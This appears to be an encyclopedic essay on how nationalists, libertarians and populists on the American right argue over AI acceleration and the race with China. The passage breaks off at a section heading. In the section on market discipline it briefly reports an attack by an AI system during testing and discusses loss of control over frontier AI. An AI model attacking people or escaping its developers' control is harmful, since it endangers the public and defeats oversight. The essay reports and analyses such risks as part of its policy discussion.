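# Nationalism, libertarianism and the political right in the debate over AI acceleration and the AI race

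## The terms of the debate and the camps in it

The political debate over AI acceleration is about how fast companies should build advanced artificial intelligence, how many legal limits governments should impose on them, and whether the United States has to build it before China does. It entered American politics after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 made it a dispute within the right, because his coalition included both technology investors who want AI quickly and populist voters who distrust the people building it. Critics on the left and in the centre also have objections, but the disagreements among conservatives were the most directly relevant to policy because Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress through 2025 and 2026.

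Much of the argument is about who may build, buy or house frontier models, AI chips and data centres. A frontier model is an AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Most are general-purpose systems that a handful of companies train at great cost. An AI chip is a processor that performs the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run such a model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. A data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with electricity and cooling.

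### Acceleration and the race

Acceleration is the view that companies should develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (The American Conservative, August 2026), Luke Nicastro picks Dean Ball as its most eloquent spokesman. Ball worked in the second Trump administration and then joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. He has compared AI to a train that can lay its own tracks, and he wrote that America's future felt exciting to him for the first time in a long while. He also conceded that there is a fine line between dynamism and chaos and that the country will probably not walk it perfectly. Supporters of acceleration can therefore expect some harm, as long as they think the gains from speed outweigh it.

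The AI race is a different claim, that states or companies are competing to reach decisive AI capabilities first. In American politics, the term nearly always refers to competition between the United States and China. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that if conservatives try to crush AI, the Chinese Communist Party wins.

People often both favor faster AI development and believe in an AI race with China, but neither view implies the other. Someone could want AI quickly for the sake of new medicines even if China were not competing. Someone else could believe firmly in the race and conclude that the government should control AI companies tightly, as it does weapons makers.

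### Nationalism, and where ultranationalism begins

Nationalism is the view that policy should serve the nation's interests and power before other goals. Trump gave an example when he wrote on Truth Social that Democrats must not cause America to lose data centres and AI to China. But nationalists can disagree about how fast to develop AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist and also a nationalist, wants the people who make AI to put the country and its citizens first, and he thinks the current chief executives don't.

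Ultranationalism is a narrower and much more loaded term than nationalism. The British historian Roger Griffin (1994) wrote in *Staging the Nation's Rebirth* that nationalism becomes ultranationalism only when it turns radically anti-liberal. In *The palingenetic core of generic fascist ideology* (2003), he specified that this nationalism is openly anti-parliamentary, and that the term also covers the many kinds of ethnocentrism that arise from vagueness about who belongs to the nation. An ultranationalist, then, places the nation, often defined by ethnicity or civilisation, above liberal rights and democratic limits.

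Griffin himself states several limits of his definition. He coined the phrase as one part of a definition of fascism, which in his account also needs a myth that the nation is about to be reborn out of decadence, so an ultranationalist is not automatically a fascist. He calls the definition an ideal type, a simplified model that a scholar invents and then judges by its usefulness, and it can't show what somebody "really" is. Griffin also excludes Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher from fascism, although they talked of national renewal, because their patriotism was not anti-liberal or anti-parliamentary.

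He also requires a regime to profess ultranationalism in its official doctrine. He notes that communist states often behaved in ultranationalist ways, but he excludes them because their official doctrine remained internationalist. This is his least convincing restriction for anyone studying a democracy, where a movement can swear loyalty to the constitution and act against it. *Working across bounded entities*, a paper on interwar Europe, points to a related gap, since regimes that borrowed from fascism without its revolution arguably did more to spread its appeal than Italy or Germany did. A person's acts therefore have to count as well as their stated doctrine.

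The glossary entry *Populist Ultra-Nationalism*, from the European Center for Populism Studies, gives a looser definition that includes "extreme devotion to one's own nation". That standard would cover many of Washington's China hawks, the people who want to restrict China's power by denying it advanced chips, and would make the term too broad to be useful.

The nearest example in AI politics is the reaction to Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist whom Trump named senior adviser on AI policy in December 2024. According to R Street Institute's *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?*, far-right ethno-nationalists attacked the appointment. A dispute about visas for skilled foreign workers then took on racial overtones about Indian immigrants. While opposing the visas is ordinary nationalism, holding an official's ancestry against him is the ethnocentrism in Griffin's definition.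 The episode meets that definition only in part, because it provides no evidence either way about hostility to parliamentary government.

### Libertarianism and populism

Libertarianism holds that people should be free to act, trade and build with as little government interference as possible. In early 2025 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a typical libertarian argument that state AI laws would mostly empower bureaucrats and trial lawyers, and would fall hardest on small companies that can't afford to comply. Libertarians often reach the same conclusions as accelerationists, but they disagree when the government offers to speed up AI development, because a consistent libertarian dislikes a subsidy or a government shareholding as much as a ban.

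Populism is the claim to speak for ordinary people against an elite. Bannon's "War Room" podcast is the clearest case. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* reported in January 2026 that he told its listeners AI "must be stopped, slowed down". He also called the heads of the leading AI companies the four horsemen of the apocalypse, and he calls the society he thinks they are building "technofeudalism". Populism appears in both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, have co-sponsored legislation to break up large technology firms.

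### Two movements that share a word

"Accelerationist" has two meanings in current politics, and confusing them is a serious mistake.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that treats faster technology and freer markets as good in themselves. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in a May 2022 post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's early text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from physics. It argues that matter that captures energy and copies itself tends to persist, and that life arose this way. In its account, intelligence speeds up this process, and markets do the same for a whole civilisation by moving resources towards the firms that use them well.

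The notes base the policy on evolutionary theory. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and argue that regulation suppresses variety and so slows adaptation. The argument is weakest where it moves from how nature tends to behave to how people ought to act. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her death is the will of the universe.

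Militant accelerationism is a terrorist doctrine, and its dominant strain is neo-fascist. Kriner, in *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism*, defines it as a set of tactics that put pressure on social divisions, often through violence, to hasten society's collapse. Kriner, Barbarossa and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Skull Mask*, call it one of the dominant terrorist movements in the Western world. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to it. When Australia's domestic intelligence chief named "accelerationists" as a threat in August 2024, he meant people like this, not software investors.

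Effective accelerationists want capitalism and industrial civilisation to grow without limit, while Kriner lists capitalism, liberal democracy and the United States among militant accelerationists' usual targets.

Both movements do draw on Nick Land, a British philosopher who argued in the 1990s that capitalism and machine intelligence were escaping human control, and who later turned against democracy. The e/acc notes credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. ISD's *Accelerationism* (2022), an explainer from a research group on extremism, counts neoreaction, the anti-democratic school of Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, as one of three sources of the neo-Nazi doctrine. The others are older white-supremacist beliefs and the writings of the American neo-Nazi James Mason, who called for collapse through violence long before Land had readers on the far right. So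 it's safer to say that the militants took some vocabulary and some contempt for democracy from Land's circle than that he founded their movement. The philosopher Vincent Lê argues in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026) that neither group understood Land, because he looked forward to neither a white state nor a human paradise.

### Three camps on the American right

City Journal divides conservatives into two camps. The tech right, the founders and investors who moved to the right mostly between 2020 and 2024, champions growth and discovery. The populist right stresses heritage and cultural values. This is a fair description of the people who argue in public, but it leaves out most Republican politicians. Nicastro's account in The American Conservative is more useful because it includes them as a third camp.

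His sceptics come mainly from the religious and populist parts of the right. They expect AI to displace workers, concentrate power in a small, unaccountable elite, and harm children and local communities. Many remember how globalisation emptied factory towns, and many draw on Christian social thought, including the Pope's 2026 encyclical on technology, *Magnifica humanitas*. The group includes Hawley and, less predictably, two more conventional Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The sceptics' proposals tend to be specific on children and construction, such as limits on minors' use of chatbots or on new data centres, but vague on jobs, where Republicans have spent decades opposing the obvious remedies.

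The techno-optimists want AI built and deployed at full speed. They are centred in Silicon Valley, and their best-known members are the investors David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI "czar", and Marc Andreessen, who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". They favour heavy investment, light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on AI. They are also comfortable treating the interests of the largest American AI companies as America's interests. Nicastro thinks this is the smallest camp and the most powerful, because of its money and its access to the White House.

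Between them is a pro-business middle that includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. Like the Chamber of Commerce, it tends to favor growth and oppose regulation, while paying some attention to complaints. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas belongs to this group, in Nicastro's view, because he has tried to balance competing interests. Many others are in it because they haven't thought much about AI. Members of the group usually side with the optimists and make minor concessions to everyone else.

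Data centres are his best illustration. They have become the public face of AI because a family can't see a model in training but can see an enormous building at the edge of town and worry about what it does to the local power supply. Nicastro says voters hate data centres for how they look and how much electricity they use. He cites no poll for this, though he does cite polling that finds majorities worried about AI in general. Companies love data centres, so the middle camp wants them to pay extra for their power or generate their own, and praises local control, but doesn't back the restrictions that the sceptics propose. Trump has called what data centres produce "LIQUID GOLD".

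The map is one journalist's judgement, and the sizes he gives the camps are estimates. He presents the camps as broad tendencies with fluid boundaries. Vice President J. D. Vance, for example, said he "could kinda go both ways" when asked on a podcast in the summer of 2025 about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

### Two issues that cut across the camps

Chip exports divide people who otherwise agree. Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, support letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Huang has a commercial interest in this, since Nvidia sells the chips. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two Washington think tanks that are friendly to AI and hostile to Beijing, oppose the sales. Both sides can believe that America is in an AI race with China and still disagree about whether selling chips helps America win it.

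The other issue is how far the public should control AI companies. Sceptics and optimists are each divided over whether the government should take equity stakes in these companies. Sceptics can see a stake as a check on billionaires or as a merger with them, while optimists can see it as patriotic investment or as socialism.

### Events, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Marc Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". |
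| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election with the support of prominent technology investors. |
| December 2024 | Trump names Sriram Krishnan senior adviser on AI policy, and far-right activists attack the choice. |
| January 2025 | Technology executives announce Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment plan, at the White House. |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a powerful, inexpensive model, and American technology stocks fall. |
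| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. |
| July 2025 | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan, and Trump signs executive orders on AI exports, data-centre permits and political neutrality in federal AI systems. |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. |
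| By August 2026 | David Sacks leaves his post as AI czar. |
| November 2026 | The United States holds midterm elections for Congress. |

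## The libertarian case for acceleration among technology investors

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has made the investors' case most fully. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that growth is the main source of human welfare, that markets find mistakes faster than officials do, that slowing AI causes deaths, and that regulation protects big companies from small ones. He calls this a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Fortune*, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is right at least that the manifesto is political, since Andreessen lists statism, central planning and socialism among his enemies.

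### Growth as the source of welfare

Andreessen argues that an economy can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources run out, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He also claims that everything good comes from growth. He thinks AI deserves special treatment because it can solve problems in every other field.

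Libertarian economists care about growth rates because growth compounds. An economy that grows 2% a year is about seven times larger after a century, while one that grows 3% is about nineteen times larger. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who directs the free-market Mercatus Center, built a moral theory on this in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. But he wants the highest *sustainable* growth, meaning growth that no collapse interrupts, and he won't trade away basic human rights for it. Andreessen doesn't set a similar condition of sustainability, and he lists "sustainability" and "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a campaign to demoralise society.

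The best objection is that a larger economy can still leave many people poorer. Andreessen replies that the public gets most of the value of inventions, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of it. He also argues that technology raises wages because it makes workers more productive and markets pay them according to their marginal productivity.

The wage argument has a gap, because technology can raise average output per worker while lowering marginal productivity, which is the output that one additional worker adds. In a standard textbook model, the wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. If output per worker is $100 and labour's share is 60%, the wage is $60. If AI then raises output per worker to $150 but takes over enough tasks to cut labour's share to 35%, the wage falls to $52.50. Andreessen also appeals to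 comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. This implies that there will be something worth paying people to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

Andreessen can still point to 300 years in which wages rose along with technology. This is good evidence about machines that replaced particular tasks, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do nearly all of them, and he expects AI to be a "universal problem solver".

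### Markets and the correction of mistakes

Andreessen takes his second claim from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that no central planner can collect it. Buyers and sellers learn some of it through prices. Andreessen adds that a seller whose customers leave must improve or close, while a government agency can carry on after a mistake.

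In July 2022, Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author called bayeslord made a more technical version of this argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They treat regulation as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system. They argue that officials predict only the first or second round of an intervention's effects and work from incomplete information, which gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. Even a state that could observe everything would have to reduce a chaotic system to a model simple enough for people to read. They add that if the people at the top become corrupt, everything below them does too.

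Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, turns the idea into a legal rule that he calls "permissionless innovation". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the rule as follows: experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In testimony to the House hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer warned that European and Californian rules would squeeze American developers from both sides. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to pause such rules while lawmakers learn about the technology.

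A serious weakness of market discipline is that it depends on unhappy customers, while many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on non-customers. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in the 1980s and 1990s to acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and it would have been satisfied with a product that helped it do so.

Libertarians can reply that this is what criminal law and liability are for, and that Thierer's rule already has an exception for concrete threats. The disagreement is over who has to show that a threat is concrete, and how soon. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, faced a hard case in August 2026, after an attack by AI during testing. Its analysis accepted that developers should take loss of control over frontier AI seriously, but concluded that they should build better test environments rather than pause, because defenders need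 frontier models to stay ahead of attackers. That is a reasonable lesson from an accident that people could study afterwards, but it doesn't help with an accident so large that nobody gets the chance to improve the tests.

### The deaths that delay causes

Andreessen claims that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and he calls preventing a life-saving AI from existing a form of murder. His examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wartime. "Murder" is a surprising word for a libertarian to choose, since libertarians usually distinguish sharply between killing someone and failing to save them. The claim makes more sense if a ban counts as an act, because an official who stops a willing seller from supplying a cure is more than a bystander. This argument is persuasive when a working treatment exists, but much less so when the treatment is one that a future AI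 system might discover.

A bigger problem is that Andreessen counts only the deaths on one side. Let D be the number of deaths that a year's delay would cause, N the number of people a global catastrophe would kill, and Δp the amount by which the delay would cut the probability of that catastrophe. The delay saves lives on average if

Δp × N > D.

Suppose that a year's delay would lead to 10 million deaths and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Then the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 800. Even someone who isn't very worried about AI might think that a well-used year could do that.

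The best libertarian reply is that delay might not reduce the risk at all. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he wrote that Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change, which suggests that the calm they want to preserve was unusual. Other opponents of a pause argue that it could make matters worse, because computing power would pile up during the pause and AI might then advance in one dangerous jump when it ended.

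*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, answers Cowen well. Engineers can predict that a certain reactor design will melt down without being able to predict the long-term effects of nuclear power. In the same way, uncertainty about AI's place in history doesn't refute a technical argument about what a particular system will do. The comparison is limited, though, because researchers understand large models far less well than engineers understand reactors. This makes both confident predictions of doom and Andreessen's certainty that *any* delay will cause deaths hard to justify.

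The same disagreement arose over a bill to pause data centre construction, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, replied that limiting computing power wouldn't gain time for safety and would only ration "progress through politics". In terms of the inequality above, they think Δp is about zero. Readers who think safety researchers would use the time well will reject their conclusion even if they accept the rest of the argument.

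### Rules that protect large firms

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, argue that regulation tends to protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. A startup begins with little more than a new idea, while established companies have money, brands, customers and influence over government. A startup that succeeds becomes an established company itself and then lobbies for rules that new rivals can't afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture. Andreessen was making the argument long before ChatGPT. a16z's *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014) records his complaint about Utah's attempt to ban the startup Zenefits.

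Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies. A $1 million compliance bill would take a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $5 million a year, but a negligible share of Google's. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that some of the firm's companies might not even have a general counsel.

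This is the strongest of the four claims, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the investors draw. A legislature can exempt small companies, for example by applying a rule only to developers above a certain revenue or amount of computing power. Rules about how companies train frontier models would mostly affect a handful of very rich developers, while rules about how companies use AI would affect thousands of small ones. Yet in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and a colleague want government to regulate harmful uses and leave model development alone, which would spare the largest AI companies too.

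a16z argues that startups are building today's models. In its recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, it claimed that all of the recent cutting-edge AI products came from startups and none from Big Tech incumbents. If so, rules on development would burden startups. But a startup that has raised billions of dollars to train models can afford the lawyers it needs to comply.

Andreessen and Horowitz's complaint that regulators stop large companies from buying startups fits poorly with the rest of the agenda. These purchases help investors, who often get their money back by selling, but they also let established companies absorb future competitors. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* charges more harshly that the agenda's real target is consumer protection, including the Federal Trade Commission's warnings to companies about using automated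 tools to mislead people. Perault told Lawfare that the firm isn't asking for special favours. Claims about investors' motives need separate evidence, and fixed costs favour large companies whatever those motives are.

### Where effective accelerationism leaves liberty behind

Effective accelerationists and libertarians both defend markets, but for different reasons. Libertarians think people have a right to trade, while Verdon and his co-author value markets because competition helps a civilisation find and use energy. Their theory would therefore give no reason to keep people free if something else did this better.

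Proponents of e/acc say it has no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of them, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They think that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might replace us, arguing that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence for this.

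Andreessen borrows some of the movement's language and names Verdon's account among his "patron saints", but he wants a very different future. He says that machines work for people and that people are the ultimate resource, and he would like the population to reach 50 billion.

Critics of accelerationism object that nature's tendencies don't tell people how to act. According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accelerationists usually reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This changes the subject from whether the future is good to whether it is avoidable. It also makes the movement's purpose unclear. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", and if that is true, it hardly needs supporters. An accelerationist could answer that people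 can still choose how fast the future arrives, but then they must also be able to slow it down.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers an alternative called d/acc that many libertarians may find more attractive. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 debate, he argued for accelerating more carefully to avoid both a concentration of power and a loss of control over AI, while Verdon argued for going as fast as possible. The e/acc label may not last. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) describes e/acc as mostly dead and rarely mentioned on Twitter or popular technology podcasts.

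### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police. He also invested early in Facebook. People often describe him as a libertarian, and he shares Andreessen's belief in growth, but his views on AI don't follow from the argument above.

Peter Thiel thinks technological progress slowed down decades ago, and has complained that we were promised flying cars and got 140 characters, the original length limit of a tweet. Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* links this to Cowen's view that progress outside computing has largely stalled since the 1970s. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel guessed that AI was roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. He wasn't sure this would be enough to end the stagnation, but he wanted to try.

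Thiel also thinks AI tends to centralise power. In a 2018 debate at Stanford, he called cryptocurrency libertarian and AI communist. The reasoning is that AI rewards whoever has the most data and computers, which is often a government. This is a problem for Andreessen's use of Hayek. If a central machine can collect and process what millions of people know, central planning becomes less hopeless and surveillance much easier. Verdon and his co-author would reply that the economy is too chaotic for even an all-seeing state to steer. They may be right about planning, but surveillance doesn't require predicting the economy.

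Thiel's fear of world government inclines him against strict limits on AI. He told Douthat that fear of catastrophes, including those from AI, could lead people to accept a single global state that promised them peace and safety, and he identifies such a state with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. Benjamin Teitelbaum, writing for the Illiberalism Studies Program, found similar ideas in the networks around Thiel. Writing from these networks often casts technologists as saviours or demons depending on whether their products help to centralise government.

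The argument can also be made without the theology. Teitelbaum uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", the power to change an institution by taking part in it, and "exit", the power to leave. He thinks the technologists around Thiel care more about exit. A world government strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would leave nowhere to exit to. This would also explain how Thiel can sell software to a national government while dreading a global one.

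There are two good objections to Thiel's argument. The first is that states already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having formed a world government, and a large data centre is not much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Thiel can answer that controls on AI would have to reach further, since the technology is useful to almost everyone. The second is that a libertarian who fears centralised power has reason to fear it in Washington too. Fang reports that Palantir, Thiel's own company, is building surveillance and identification tools for Trump's mass deportations, and Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist would find such tools useful.

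### Where libertarians part from nationalists

Libertarians can oppose an AI law because it restricts freedom, while nationalists can oppose the same law because it might slow America down. Their alliance is most strained when the government offers to help.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* supports the administration's light approach to regulation but opposes its proposed grants and tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI. If the technology is as useful as its supporters believe, companies will buy it without help. A nationalist can reply that China subsidises its companies and that the market won't pay for military advantage. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, opposed imitating Beijing in a December 2022 op-ed headlined "America Won't Beat China by Becoming China".

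In August 2025 the Trump administration converted federal grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A nationalist can defend this as a way to keep a strategic industry at home and give taxpayers a share of the profit. To a libertarian it is a clear case of regulatory capture, because the government now makes money when one of the companies it regulates beats its rivals.

Andreessen describes technology as universalist and indifferent to race or national origin, and he and Horowitz want more skilled immigrants. Nationalists are divided on this. In a 2024 Econlib piece, the economist Scott Sumner contrasts a "nostalgic" nationalism that aims to bring back the steel mills and car plants of the 1950s with a "future-oriented" one that would import far more engineers from India and China to win the AI race. He doubts that the second is really nationalism. It does serve national power,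 but he is right that many nationalists would reject it. The technology investors haven't defended immigration consistently either. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade*, many on the tech right support immigration but will tolerate a crackdown, because they expect one to speed up automation or to make no difference to a high-tech economy.

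Most libertarians accept national defence as a proper job for government, so selling drones to the Pentagon doesn't contradict their principles. They worry that military contracts bring secrecy, surveillance and companies that can't survive without the state. People in Silicon Valley once shared some of these worries. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

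### American Dynamism

Some investors now combine the two outlooks under the name "American Dynamism", which Andreessen Horowitz has used since 2022 for its investments in companies that serve the national interest. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* describes a broader movement that grew out of aerospace, defence and manufacturing companies around Los Angeles and aims to revive public infrastructure and institutions.

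The change of direction was smaller than it looks, because technology founders were never very libertarian. American Affairs cites a 2017 study in which only 24% of technology elites wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The technology elites supported higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, but they disliked regulation and unions, and 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers. Greg Ferenstein, one of the study's authors, called their ideology "pro-market" but "not pro-liberty". The state also helped build their industry. Fang notes that Stanford's income from government contracts and grants rose from under $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960, and that the missile-maker Lockheed was once the largest employer in Santa Clara County.

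Business conditions then gave investors a reason to turn back to the government. Thiel suggested in 2018 that consumer internet companies might have few big breakthroughs left. Rockets, weapons and factories need far more money than apps, and the government is often the main customer. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China made it more eager to buy. By Fang's account, venture investment in American defence startups rose more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to around $3 billion. In August 2024 the startup incubator Y Combinator backed its first weapons company, which plans to build cheap anti-ship missiles for a possible war over Taiwan.

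In his manifesto, Andreessen had already argued that military, economic and cultural strength all flow from technological strength, and that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. Someone who accepts this can support markets because they make the nation strong. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, applies the same reasoning to the Pentagon, complaining that everyone has given up on communism except Cuba and the Defense Department. The number of large defence contractors has fallen from more than 50 to five since 1993, and he wants startups to bring back competition.

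Sankar's argument is consistent with small government, since the state has to buy weapons from somebody and competition should make them better and cheaper. Other parts of the programme are harder to reconcile with small government. Andreessen described central planning as "doomed to fail" in his manifesto, but nine months later he and Horowitz called for policies to rebuild American manufacturing around AI and for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed abroad. Officials would have to decide which industries and companies to help, and they would face the shortage of knowledge that Hayek described.

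Tariffs have already divided people who agree about AI. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, sees them as a good start to a manufacturing revival, though he thinks automation matters more. Brian Chau, who used to run a group that lobbies for AI deregulation, suggested to the Washington Examiner that Trump's tariffs were capricious and ill-conceived. Andreessen and Horowitz's theory of capture gives libertarians another reason to distrust such programmes, since it implies that the companies with the most influence in Washington would get most of the benefits.

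## The nationalist case for beating China to advanced AI

Two months after becoming vice president, J. D. Vance told founders and investors at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit that Americans shouldn't fear productive new technologies and should "seek to dominate them" (*Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, 2025). He knew some of these people well. Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024) traces his career from meeting Thiel as a law student in 2011 to working at one of Thiel's funds and then starting his own venture firm, in which Andreessen invested. But his case for AI was mostly about national power, and it could persuade someone with no interest in free markets.

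The nationalist argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that builds it first a lasting military and economic advantage.
2. China will build it whatever the United States does.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk that comes from hurrying.
4. Domestic regulation costs time that America can't win back.

If all four claims are true, the United States should build advanced AI as fast as it can and avoid rules that slow it down. All four are necessary, because someone who accepts only the first three can still support rules that cause very little delay.

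### A lasting advantage

Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. David Sacks had made the argument more fully when the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. He said that AI could alter the balance of power in the world, and that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power.

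Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) that a lead of a few months in AI could become a lead of many years in military technology. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and thought it plausible that AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run a huge number of copies of such a system to improve AI. He thought they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The superintelligent systems could then design weapons. Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with much better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers.

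The essay circulated widely, and Fang credits it with giving China hawks in California and Washington their idea of a decisive arms race. Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund that bets on AI.

The hardest part of this premise to defend is that the advantage would last. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. For an advantage in AI to last longer, AI would have to improve itself faster than a rival could copy or steal the improvements, or the leading country would have to use its advantage to stop the rival from catching up. Aschenbrenner urged AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely because a theft could erase America's lead.

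Vance's account of globalisation also counts against a lasting advantage. He told the summit that rich countries had assumed poorer ones would always trail behind and make only the simple parts. The poorer countries then learned to design things too. Chinese AI companies could catch up in a similar way, unless self-improving AI makes this industry different.

The economic part of the premise is weaker than the military part. A country can get rich from a technology that somebody else invented, as most countries have from electricity. Being first matters much more if the winner can keep the technology to itself.

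### Whether China would build it anyway

Vance supported the second premise with an example from shipbuilding. During the Second World War, American shipyards built three Liberty ships every two days. By 2025, he said, the United States was building about five commercial ships a year, while China was building more than the rest of the world combined. He then asked whether a government like China's would pass up the chance to use AI, or any other technology, to advance its interests and undermine its rivals.

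Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its legal counsel, made the military version of this argument in their book *The Technological Republic* (2025). They wrote that America's adversaries won't stop to hold theatrical debates about whether to develop technology with military uses. Sacks applied the same reasoning to regulation in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its model. He wrote on X that Joe Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and that it obviously would not.

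Aschenbrenner described how China could win by stealing the algorithms and by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as America has in total. Jacob Helberg, a former Palantir adviser who became an under-secretary of state in the second Trump administration, has said that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 the commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

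The premise combines the claim that China will develop powerful AI, which hardly anyone disputes, with the stronger claim that China would keep racing towards superintelligence at the same speed even if the United States slowed down. The nationalist argument depends on the stronger claim. Shipbuilding is poor evidence for it, because it fits about as well with a government that mainly wants AI in its factories. Fang finds no definitive evidence that AGI is among Beijing's top priorities. The premise would also fail if Chinese leaders were racing mainly because the Americans were, or if the two governments could agree on limits and check that both were keeping to them.

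Even if China can't be stopped from building dangerous AI, it doesn't follow that America should hurry. Winning the race wouldn't by itself prevent that AI from existing. Being first would help only if it let the United States defend itself against the Chinese system or persuade Beijing not to build it.

### A Chinese victory and the risk of haste

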